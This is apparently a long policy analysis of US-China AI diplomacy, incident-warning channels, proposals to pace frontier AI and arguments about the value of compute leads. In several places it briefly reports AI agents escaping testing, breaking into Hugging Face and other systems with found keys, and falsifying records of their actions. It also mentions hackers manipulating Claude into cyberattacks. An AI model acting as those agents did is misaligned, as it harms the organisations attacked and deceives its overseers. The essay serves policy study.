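Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Two months later, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the governments had announced few details. It quoted Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, who thought the talks were worth having even if they produced nothing, because they offer "visibility into where China is going". Chinese officials can presumably learn as much about the United States.

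The new dialogue began on 20 September in New York, during trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which has only one sentence on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

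Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva meeting, but economic officials now lead the talks and discuss AI alongside tariffs. This makes it easier to exchange a concession on AI for something else, but a trade dispute could also end the AI talks. China has suspended safety talks over unrelated disputes before, as in July 2024, when it broke off discussions on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

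Trump showed no interest in new limits. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Two days later, just before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Department of Justice. Prosecutors can deter people who misuse AI, but they protect much less against an attack that no human directed, such as the one on Hugging Face.

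Hours later Xi, standing beside Trump, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump's Treasury secretary had already proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

The summit turned that proposal into an agreement. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel "for SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel "for AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

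The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing went on calling it AI, including in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua. The name hardly matters, but the two governments evidently give different accounts of what they agreed to call it.

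Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That goes further than the passages ChinaTechNews quotes from both official texts, which promise only to exchange views and set up the channel. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though it cites analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

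### The incident channel

An incident channel is a direct line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what a warning would contain. Bessent told an American audience in November that the two governments were still setting up the channel, according to the Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. A week later, the public still didn't know who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

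Earlier lines of communication between Washington and Beijing have failed in crises. The two presidents got a hotline in 1998. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, and President Jiang Zemin didn't take President Bill Clinton's call for about a week. When an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

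In each case the equipment worked. Chinese officials often can't speak until their leaders have settled on a position, and Beijing also uses silence to show anger. But China does sometimes give warnings. In September 2024 it told the United States that it was about to test a long-range missile over the Pacific. Beijing had planned and controlled that test and had no reason to be embarrassed by it, whereas an AI accident would be unplanned, outside its control and embarrassing.

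A staffed office that sends standard messages would probably work better than a telephone line between leaders. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have run Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, where officials on duty around the clock exchange notices of missile launches and other events in agreed formats, without a president having to decide whether to answer a call. There is also a precedent for defining a reportable accident. The Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Within six months governments had drawn up a convention that requires a country to report any nuclear accident likely to send harmful radiation across a border, and to say when and where it happened. China and the United States both belong to it.

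AI has no equivalent of the Swedish instruments. OpenAI took eight days to notice its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and until then Washington couldn't have warned anyone. If the agents had attacked a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might well have blamed the US government. A message saying "this is an accident and we are stopping it" could then have been extremely valuable.

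But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. To be believed, the sender would have to provide evidence, such as records of what the agents had been doing, and those records might reveal company secrets or security weaknesses. Sending a warning could also be risky, because a rival would learn that one of the sender's developers had lost control of an AI system. The two governments therefore need to agree beforehand what evidence to send and what the recipient may do with it. They also need domestic rules that make companies report incidents promptly, so that each government learns of them in time to warn the other.

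### Shenzhen and the November session

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day new US limits on renting chips to Chinese firms took effect. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing the agreement in three slightly different ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

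The difference between "any" and "major" is large. An autonomous drone that picks its own target breaks the first version but perhaps not the others. "Involved" is also weaker than "control," the word used in the Lima statement. An officer given one minute to approve 200 targets chosen by an AI system is involved but can't judge whether the choices are right.

Beijing's account is more general. According to Xinhua's Russian service, Xi said that the two countries should step up contacts, prevent AI risks and keep AI always under human control. His reported remarks are consistent with what Bessent described but don't mention the armed forces. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could include AI. The two governments have not published matching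 text, so the main evidence for the military promise is one American official's television interview.

It isn't clear whether the AI dialogue held its November session. When a reporter asked in October for the date and the rank of the participants, China's foreign ministry referred the question to "the competent department", according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. EconoTimes described the session as still due on 17 November. A week later the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place. Officials may have met quietly, or counted their conversations around the Shenzhen summit as the session.

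The presidents expect to meet for a fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs will probably take up much of the meeting, because the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A wider G20 agreement on AI looks unlikely, because Washington had already stripped down the summit's agenda by July (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*).

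### Rival groupings

Both governments have also been gathering partners. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, China pitches the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than leave it to a few American companies. In September Pakistan, a founding member of the organization, warned at the UN Security Council that governments must not use safety as an excuse to deny others technology.

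France led a separate effort, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, The Next Web reported. Signatories included Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call could still give companies practice in reporting incidents, but it can't settle what the United States and China will accept from each other.

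That same month the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman responded that nobody should divide AI along ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive small circles", China News Service reported. Beijing says it wants the United Nations at the centre but is also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. In October Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026).

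China's public position is therefore more favourable to common rules than Trump's, but China gives up little by holding it while Trump refuses. Beijing also wants looser chip controls, and talking about cooperation helps it argue for them. A concrete American offer would test China's intentions much better than speeches do.

### From warnings to a joint slowdown

Warning each other of incidents is the easiest form of cooperation because neither country has to give up any capability. Sharing ways of testing AI is somewhat harder, since a rival can learn something from a good test. Bans on specific uses require each government to control its own companies and agencies. Slowing AI development together is the hardest, because each country considers the work vital.

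Amodei proposed a different order of steps to the Security Council on 23 September. He would begin with small bans that every country could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check compliance, and then set up a global alert system. This order makes sense if the aim is to get signatures quickly, because a ban on something nobody admits to wanting is easy to sign. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how easily a state can break such a ban in secret.

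*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) examines how joint safety research could backfire by advancing dangerous capabilities, exposing sensitive information or giving a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

A device that checks what a data centre is doing doesn't help anyone build a better model. The two countries have good reason to design it together, since both would have to trust it. A protocol such as a checklist for closing the escape routes that OpenAI's agents used would likewise protect both Chinese and American laboratories without helping either make its agents smarter.

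Other safety research is riskier to share. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain useful instructions for making one. Testers need techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, but those techniques also help developers improve the model. Even work on making models do what people want can make the models more valuable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly for this purpose, and it then helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

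Some of this sharing needs no treaty. Researchers can publish a protocol, and anyone can run a published test on an open-weight model. But outsiders can't see how a company tests its unreleased models unless the company or its government agrees to show them, and the most serious known escape began during that kind of testing.

**Bans on specific uses.** The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to make biological weapons, with or without AI, so a useful new agreement would focus on the models companies release to the public. The United States and China could each ban the release of models that give an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. If a model's weights were open, either country could check compliance by downloading and testing it, without inspectors or access to the developer's secrets. This would usually reveal a breach only after release, when the model could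 no longer be recalled, but the breach would be public.

Both governments have a strong interest in such a ban, because terrorists could attack either country. But both governments hack, so a promise to keep AI out of hacking would be about as reliable as the 2015 promise on commercial spying. A ban only on attacks against hospitals or nuclear command systems would require them to give up less, though it would often be hard to prove who was behind an attack.

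**Joint pacing.** A shared slowdown needs all the tools for checking compliance. Unlike the easier steps, it also raises the question of who stays ahead. If both countries slow down equally, the United States keeps its lead, which Washington would like but which would require Beijing to agree to remain second.

### Three proposals

Ten days before the New York meeting, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposed a modest agenda for talks in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It wanted the two governments to find a way to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore what else they might agree on. It hoped this would create room to keep AI under human control while the countries kept competing.

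The incident channel lacks definitions, and these are hard to agree on because the two sides mean different things by "AI safety". There are signs of overlap, though. In October, a commentary by the state-run China Economic Net listed four subjects for the dialogue that could also be on an American list: the limits of AI's use, control over AI systems, malicious use and emergencies.

The weakness of this agenda is its slow pace. Four months passed between the Beijing summit and the first session. Another year of talks on definitions could still be useful, but it wouldn't slow a development that Amodei thinks might become dangerous within six to twelve months.

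Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks the two countries should agree in advance on signs of danger and on which work will slow or stop when they appear, rather than bargain over how fast AI may advance. Her examples of these signs include rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards biological or cyber weapons, and unusual jumps in computing power.

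Wagman reasons that neither government gains from an AI that escapes control, however much they disagree about censorship or military power. Each can commit to slowing or stopping AI development in circumstances that may never arise, which is politically easier than accepting a permanent limit on its speed. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and asks only that cheating be too risky to be worthwhile.

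Several of her signs may already have appeared. AI now does far more of Anthropic's own research than it used to, and OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions. If the governments set the thresholds at today's levels, the limits on AI development would take effect immediately. To avoid that by setting them higher, they would need to know how much higher is safe, and researchers disagree about that.

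The signs would also usually appear first in the country that is ahead. Suppose an American company is seven months ahead, crosses a threshold and has to stop for six months. If its Chinese rival keeps going until it reaches the same threshold, the American lead falls to one month. The pact could instead require both countries to stop as soon as either crosses the threshold, which would preserve the lead. But then Beijing would have to halt its companies because of a model it had never seen, relying on the word of the country that benefits from the halt.

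Penalties are another difficulty. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering. Its members review one another's rules and publish lists of countries that fall short, and banks then treat those countries with more caution. That pressure works well on a small state that needs foreign banks. Other countries could not easily punish China or the United States, so each would have to punish the other.

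**Throttling.** In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently behind, so Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual one. The threat could cover trade in general or only what China's AI industry needs. China would then compare a deal with the losses it would suffer without one, rather than with an unimpeded chance to take the lead.

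The payoffs in the RAND model show how large the threatened penalty has to be. When haste adds little danger (c = 1), China gets 6 if both countries are careful and 7 if it alone accelerates, so any penalty above 1 removes the incentive to cheat. If China expects the United States to accelerate, it gets 3 by being careful and 5 by accelerating too, so the penalty has to exceed 2.

Now suppose Washington threatens China with a penalty of 3 for accelerating. China then does better to be careful whatever the United States does. But if China is careful, the United States gets 7 by accelerating, which leaves China with 3, and only 6 by keeping its side of the bargain. Because Beijing can foresee this, a threat strong enough to restrain China makes a deal less attractive to it unless something also restrains Washington.

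China also has a threat that might do so, since it can again cut off minerals that American manufacturers use. If each country could impose a penalty of 3 on the other for accelerating, both would do best to be careful. In practice, neither can set its penalties that precisely, and trading penalties could just as easily lead to an ordinary trade war in which both countries build AI faster to depend less on each other.

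The American threat also has to be believable. Broad cuts in trade would hurt American importers and farmers, and Trump wants to extend his truce with China. Bessent says the United States doesn't want to separate its economy from China's. A threat over chips would hurt Americans less, but the United States already restricts the best ones, and Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they are allowed to buy.

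An offer to relax those controls might achieve more than a threat to tighten them, because relaxing them was one of Xi's main requests in September. But relaxing them would also give China more computing power to use if the deal collapsed. Washington could limit that danger by releasing chips in small batches, each only after China had complied with the previous stage.

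## Weighing the lead against the risk

Any bargain that slows American AI or sends China more chips would shrink the United States' lead, so Washington has to decide what that lead is worth. The third premise of the argument for staying ahead is that the lead is worth more than the safety gained by slowing down. Supporters have a serious case, but it depends on several steps they often leave out.

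### Two versions of 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic made the case by describing two futures. In the better one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped most distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so a capability that appears in the United States in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. Security teams use that time to shut Chinese hackers out of American networks. Other countries build on American AI and join the coalition that writes the rules, and Washington gains leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on safety and trade.

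In the worse future, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, but China deploys its models faster in its factories, armed forces and security services. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough. Chinese hackers gain access to critical infrastructure in most of the world.

Anthropic's best argument is that AI could strengthen repression. Dictators have always needed many people to watch, arrest and sometimes shoot others, and these enforcers can refuse. AI could do much of their work without ever refusing. A government that no longer depended on its police and soldiers might be very hard to remove, and it could sell the same tools to others.

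The military argument for a US lead starts with an existing model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave selected partners access to it in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the flaws it found to break into computers before anyone repaired them.

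In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025) had made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. He described how hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had manipulated Claude into attacking about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work. He asked the senators to keep chips such as the H200 out of China, but later that month Trump agreed to sell them. The hacking supports Chhabra's warning about what AI can do, but it also shows a limit of having the best model, because the attackers were able to use it.

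Some supporters go further and say that a lost lead could never be recovered. In a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have caught up by building more of them. But better AI helps to build still better AI. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of Anduril, who warns that once a country falls behind in AI it may be "impossible for you to ever catch up". If he is right, a government should accept a lot of risk to avoid losing its lead. Anduril sells AI-driven weapons, so it benefits when governments believe this.

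### From a better model to power over a rival

Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the rest of the argument is more asserted than proved. He asks what the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long, and how that lead would become military domination.

A lead matters most where it lets one side do something to the other that the other can't prevent. Hacking is the clearest current example, since the best American models could take over computers through browser flaws that Kimi K3 failed to exploit. A similar lead in proving theorems would give a country much less power over others.

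Anthropic names four areas of competition: how capable the models are, how widely a country uses them, whose AI the rest of the world uses, and whether society stays stable through the economic upheaval. It ranks capability first but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by using them better. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as already doing much the same by spreading cheap, near-frontier models. The United States could therefore have a 12-month lead in capability while China leads in use.

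The length of lead needed also depends on the task. A few months may be enough to repair a browser, but hospitals and power companies can take years to replace old equipment. Setting international standards usually takes years as well. American models are now months ahead, which is useful for repairing browsers but not much help with replacing equipment or setting standards.

Brose's claim about permanence confuses the gap in capability with the gap in time. Suppose both countries' AI doubles in capability every six months and China is six months behind. The American models are always twice as capable, and the absolute gap keeps growing, but China still reaches each level six months later. Even if progress speeds up as AI improves, a follower on the same path arrives six months late. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use those six months to stop the follower, or find a path that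 the follower can't take. Stopping a nuclear-armed state would require coercion that its weapons couldn't deter.

Turning a model into military strength also takes factories, minerals and electricity. Amodei's example of Chinese dominance is AI-driven drones, and China is well placed to build them. According to Chhabra, China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. In 2024 it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than ten times the American increase. Chhabra concludes that the United States must hurry to use AI in industry. Given these figures, China might get more military power than the United States from equally good models, so matching China's models might not be enough.

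*Tom Davidson's Shortform* describes a scenario in which superintelligence gives the United States as much as 99% of world output. But Davidson finds it unclear which country would build superintelligence first, or which would come out ahead in any burst of industrial growth that followed.

One study, summarised in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of the AI research group Forethought, estimates how likely an early lead is to become permanent, though only in space. A country with advanced AI and cheap rockets might put up satellites that destroy its rivals' rockets at launch, at an initial cost of $150 billion to $390 billion. Rivals could launch too many rockets to stop, attack the satellites or threaten war on Earth. The study gives a 5% chance that the first mover gains a decisive advantage, an 85% chance that it gains a big lead that others can recover from, and a 10% chance that space leaves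 the balance of power much as it was. These are personal judgements, but the people who made them take explosive AI progress seriously and still think a recoverable lead is the most likely outcome.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. The charge is only partly fair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the same alignment risks, and could dominate democracies "even if they avoid those risks". A Chinese lead might therefore be bad in two ways. An American lead removes the danger of Chinese domination, but it reduces the alignment risk only if American companies are more careful.

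### How American dominance looks from Beijing

Chinese leaders can make the same argument for getting ahead of the United States. In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That same month the White House called its goal "global dominance". Chhabra told the senators that the main question was how to keep China behind "for as long as possible".

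From Beijing's point of view, Anthropic's better future is one in which a rival can enter Chinese networks at will, decide which technology China may buy, and use its advantage to extract trade concessions. A ruling party that American officials describe as the enemy can take little comfort in Anthropic's promise that democracies would use the lead responsibly. American allies have some reason to worry too. Davidson expects medium-sized democracies to be "left in the dust" unless they bargain for access to American AI while the United States still needs their help against China.

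The fear matters whether or not it is justified, because Beijing may act on it. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort while they still could. They would do so only if they believed that AGI was near and decisive. China's published plans give little sign of that belief, though a growing American lead could change its leaders' view.

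### Nine times the compute

Parrack (2026) thinks it is a mistake to measure the lead in months that a slowdown would use up, as most of this debate does. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis he wrote for Forethought in October, he assumes that pacing is a good idea for safety and asks whether it would damage American security. The pacing he has in mind limits only research, for example by capping the compute companies use for it, while they continue to sell and use AI.

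He concludes that the United States can slow its research without losing its main advantage, which is having about nine times as much AI compute as China.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that compute matters more than the gap between models. It put the American share of the world's compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. It pointed out that companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, and that the rest lets a country deploy AI widely, try more ideas and sell AI services abroad.

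Parrack derives two advantages from the ratio, the first of which is faster research. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make the American company's research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Speed increases less than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. His figures fit a rule in which speed grows with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9.

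On that rule, the American company could match its Chinese rival's research speed with 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the rival, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast. In a year it would do as much research as the rival does in 17 months, so its lead would grow by about five months even though it wasn't using all its compute for research.

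The second advantage is that the United States could run more AI than China. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and each spends 0.5 on research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI models, 17 times China's 0.5. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, with plenty left over for the rest of the economy.

The figure of 17 assumes that the whole United States uses no more compute for research than China does. If three American companies each matched the entire Chinese research effort, they would use 1.5 units and leave 15 times as much as China has left. A government also can't always make up for a weaker model by running more copies of it. A thousand copies of a model that can't find a security flaw may not stop one copy of a model that can. Private companies also own most American compute and use it to serve customers,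 so Washington would need some way to call on it in a crisis.

Parrack adds that haste can also cause setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. After the Hugging Face incident, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German software wiki to use as a message board, reached a non-public Australian Medicare portal and pulled US census data with access keys they had found online. By the time he wrote, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. OpenAI might have avoided much of this by working at a steadier pace, and progressed just as fast overall. But it is still close to the frontier, so the setbacks don't show that its haste put it behind.

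His argument about theft is stronger. Leading American companies aren't on course to protect their models from a determined state. If China can copy the weights or the main research secrets, the United States could lose the advantage from months of work overnight. A slowdown would give the companies time to secure both, but only if someone made them use it for that.

### Three ways the advantage could fail

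Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States didn't, if export controls failed, or if the United States lost its lead by accident.

**China pools its compute.** National totals can mislead because no single American company has all the American chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the key question is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one place. It judged that China had enough to match training runs that use about 100,000 chips, and perhaps 300,000 to 500,000, but it expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030. Kaplan's evidence that recent Claude models needed fairly small training runs suggests that the threshold is easier for China to reach.

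A rough calculation suggests that pooling would make a real difference. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of 16 million H100s at the end of 2025. If China had 9% to 12% of them, it had 1.4 to 1.9 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million, an average of at most about 1.3 million each. A Chinese project with every chip in the country might therefore have had at least as much compute as a typical leading American company.

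China would have to make large sacrifices to pool its chips. It would have to switch off the AI services that its companies sell and suspend its plan to spread AI through the economy. The chips are also in many places and come in several designs that don't work well together. American companies could respond by sharing research or pooling their own chips, which would restore an American advantage of about nine to one, but they would need government permission and some preparation, and they currently have neither. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the United States can pace safely without planning for an emergency.

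The American advantage in compute depends partly on policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, put it at about ten to one and growing. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises his estimates that different export policies could move the ratio between 30 and 1.7, while safety rules would add at most 1% or 2% to the cost of training. If he is right, a government worried about losing to China should care much more about chips than about safety rules. Pacing would give up more of the lead than ordinary safety rules, though, because it slows research on purpose.

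The estimates below use the square-root rule for research speed. The last column shows the case where China spends half its compute on research and the United States spends the same amount.

| American compute per unit of Chinese compute | Source of the ratio | Research speed, if both spend the same share | American compute left for other uses, relative to China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Alexander, strict controls | 5.5 times | 59 times |
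| 11 | A study cited by Anthropic, tighter controls | 3.3 times | 21 times |
| 9 | Parrack | 3 times | 17 times |
| 1.7 | Alexander, weak controls | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |

Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by the China analyst Dan Wang, puts the current ratio at about seven, which would leave 13 times as much compute for other uses. The conclusion is much the same at nine or eleven but quite different at 1.7, because the United States could no longer slow down and rely on sheer quantity.

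The controls will probably hold for a few years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects the Chinese chipmaker SMIC still to be catching up in 2027 and 2028, partly because only one company makes the machines it needs. But it warns that poor enforcement could let China make significant quantities of chips at home. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* thinks the controls can delay China by a handful of years but can't stop it for good. Parrack's argument is therefore stronger for a slowdown that starts soon than for one that starts in 2032.

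**The lead is lost by accident.** A government that slows down on purpose has to know how close its rival is. Suppose the American lead is seven months and American research runs at half the Chinese speed. The lead then shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 14 months. If American intelligence about Chinese models is four months out of date, the true lead is two months shorter than it looks, so Washington should speed up again while it still appears to be ahead. A secret Chinese breakthrough would leave less time.

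Compute helps here as well. If an American company fell three months behind and then did research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rivals, it would gain 0.9 months every month and catch up in a little over three months. That wouldn't help if Chinese AI had already begun to speed up its own improvement, or if Beijing used the three months to do something irreversible. The company could therefore recover from the accident in most futures, though the accident would be disastrous in the one Brose describes.

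### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman, whose stag hunt model of racing appeared earlier, accept that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that anyone who believes this has reason not to race.

They think such an AI would invite attack, endanger its makers if it escaped control, and let the few people in charge of it seize power at home. Forethought has looked at this last danger in an automated military, where a single hack, coup or misaligned system could turn a decisive share of the force against its owners.

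An article in Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion because the contest is close. It argues that a country sure to win a race for world dominance has good reason to compete. When two countries are almost level, however, each faces a real chance of being dominated permanently, and the closer they get to the finish, the less either should want to continue. This is sound advice for a cautious government, but a government that expects its rival to continue anyway could decide to speed up instead.

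*The Manhattan Trap* has three main weaknesses. It applies only to a race for something decisive. Anthropic says there is no finish line and wants an advantage in an ongoing contest, so most of the argument passes it by. (It does apply to Brose, who thinks a lead could be permanent.)

Katzke and Futerman's 11% threshold for the stag hunt also depends on how bad it would be to hold back alone. They scored that outcome at 0 and racing together at 1, which makes the two almost equally bad. If holding back alone meant permanent subjugation and scored −20, the country would need to be more than 72% confident that the other would hold back too. People who fear Chinese dominance most would choose a score something like −20.

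Finally, a government that accepts every step of the argument still needs a way to stop at the same time as the other. The argument gives both sides a reason to make an agreement, but neither can safely stop without checking what the other is doing.

### Would rivals sabotage the winner?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that rivals wouldn't wait for an agreement, and that a state that saw another making a bid for dominance would sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

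The sabotage could start with spying and escalate to secret tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and finally missile strikes on data centres. Because each side could expect this, neither would gain by trying to pull far ahead. The paper called for governments to say clearly what they would attack and why, and to keep large data centres away from cities. It opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI, partly because a huge project in the desert would be easy to find and would invite attack. Wang had earlier urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to meet the Chinese threat, so the argument didn't come from people who wanted the United States to do less.

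The first difficulty is knowing when to strike. A missile launch is a clear event, but AI research advances in many small steps, most of them inside software. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this the theory's observability problem. A state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If frontier training runs need only a few thousand chips, they will be even harder to spot.

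Sabotage also tends to delay a programme without ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret effort. AI would be harder to destroy, because a company can keep copies of its models and code in several places.

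States have usually been afraid to strike a major power. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. An attack on data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia could start a war between nuclear powers. Threatening such an attack would be frightening but not entirely believable, and it would encourage both sides to hide their projects, which would make verification harder.

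Hendrycks and his co-authors don't need to be certain that a bid for dominance would provoke an attack. Even a 20% chance would be a major drawback to weigh against the benefits. Their theory also applies to both countries. If sabotage can stop the United States from breaking away, it can stop China too, which makes falling a few months behind less frightening. Supporters of a sprint would have to explain both why China couldn't stop the United States and why the United States couldn't stop China.

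### Four courses

Washington's options fall roughly into four groups.

| Course | What it protects | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race without limits | The lead in research | Confidence that AI is controllable | Haste causes a disaster |
| Race while sharing warnings | The lead, and time to respond to accidents | Prompt, credible reports | A warning arrives too late |
| Slow together under verification | Time for safety work in both countries | Inspections, and terms China accepts | Secret cheating, or a withdrawal |
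| Slow alone | Time for safety work in American companies | A reliable view of Chinese progress | China overtakes |

Racing without limits is the simplest approach because it requires no cooperation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes it as resting on the belief that a country can make AI safe by removing safeguards, and argues that it creates shared danger instead of strength. The description fits some campaigners better than it fits Anthropic, which wants both a lead and more testing.

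Racing while sharing warnings is closest to present policy. Neither side gives up much by sharing warnings, so almost any benefit makes this better than racing without sharing them. But a warning helps only after something has gone wrong, and an AI that could take over much of the internet might leave little time to act on one.

Slowing together offers the most safety if it works, because neither country has to worry as much about being overtaken. It also has the most requirements. China must accept the terms, inspectors must find cheating within months, and both governments must keep to the agreement after their leaders change.

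Supporters of slowing down unilaterally rarely propose an unconditional stop. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a company that halts capability research, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. He admits this is harder than it sounds, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working. Amodei also accepts slowing within democracies, but only as much as their lead allows.

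A government could do something similar for a whole industry. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a temporary legal ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could tell companies to use all their compute to run existing models, which would be fairly simple to enforce. The ban would also leave Chinese companies with fewer new American models to distil, so China would probably slow down somewhat.

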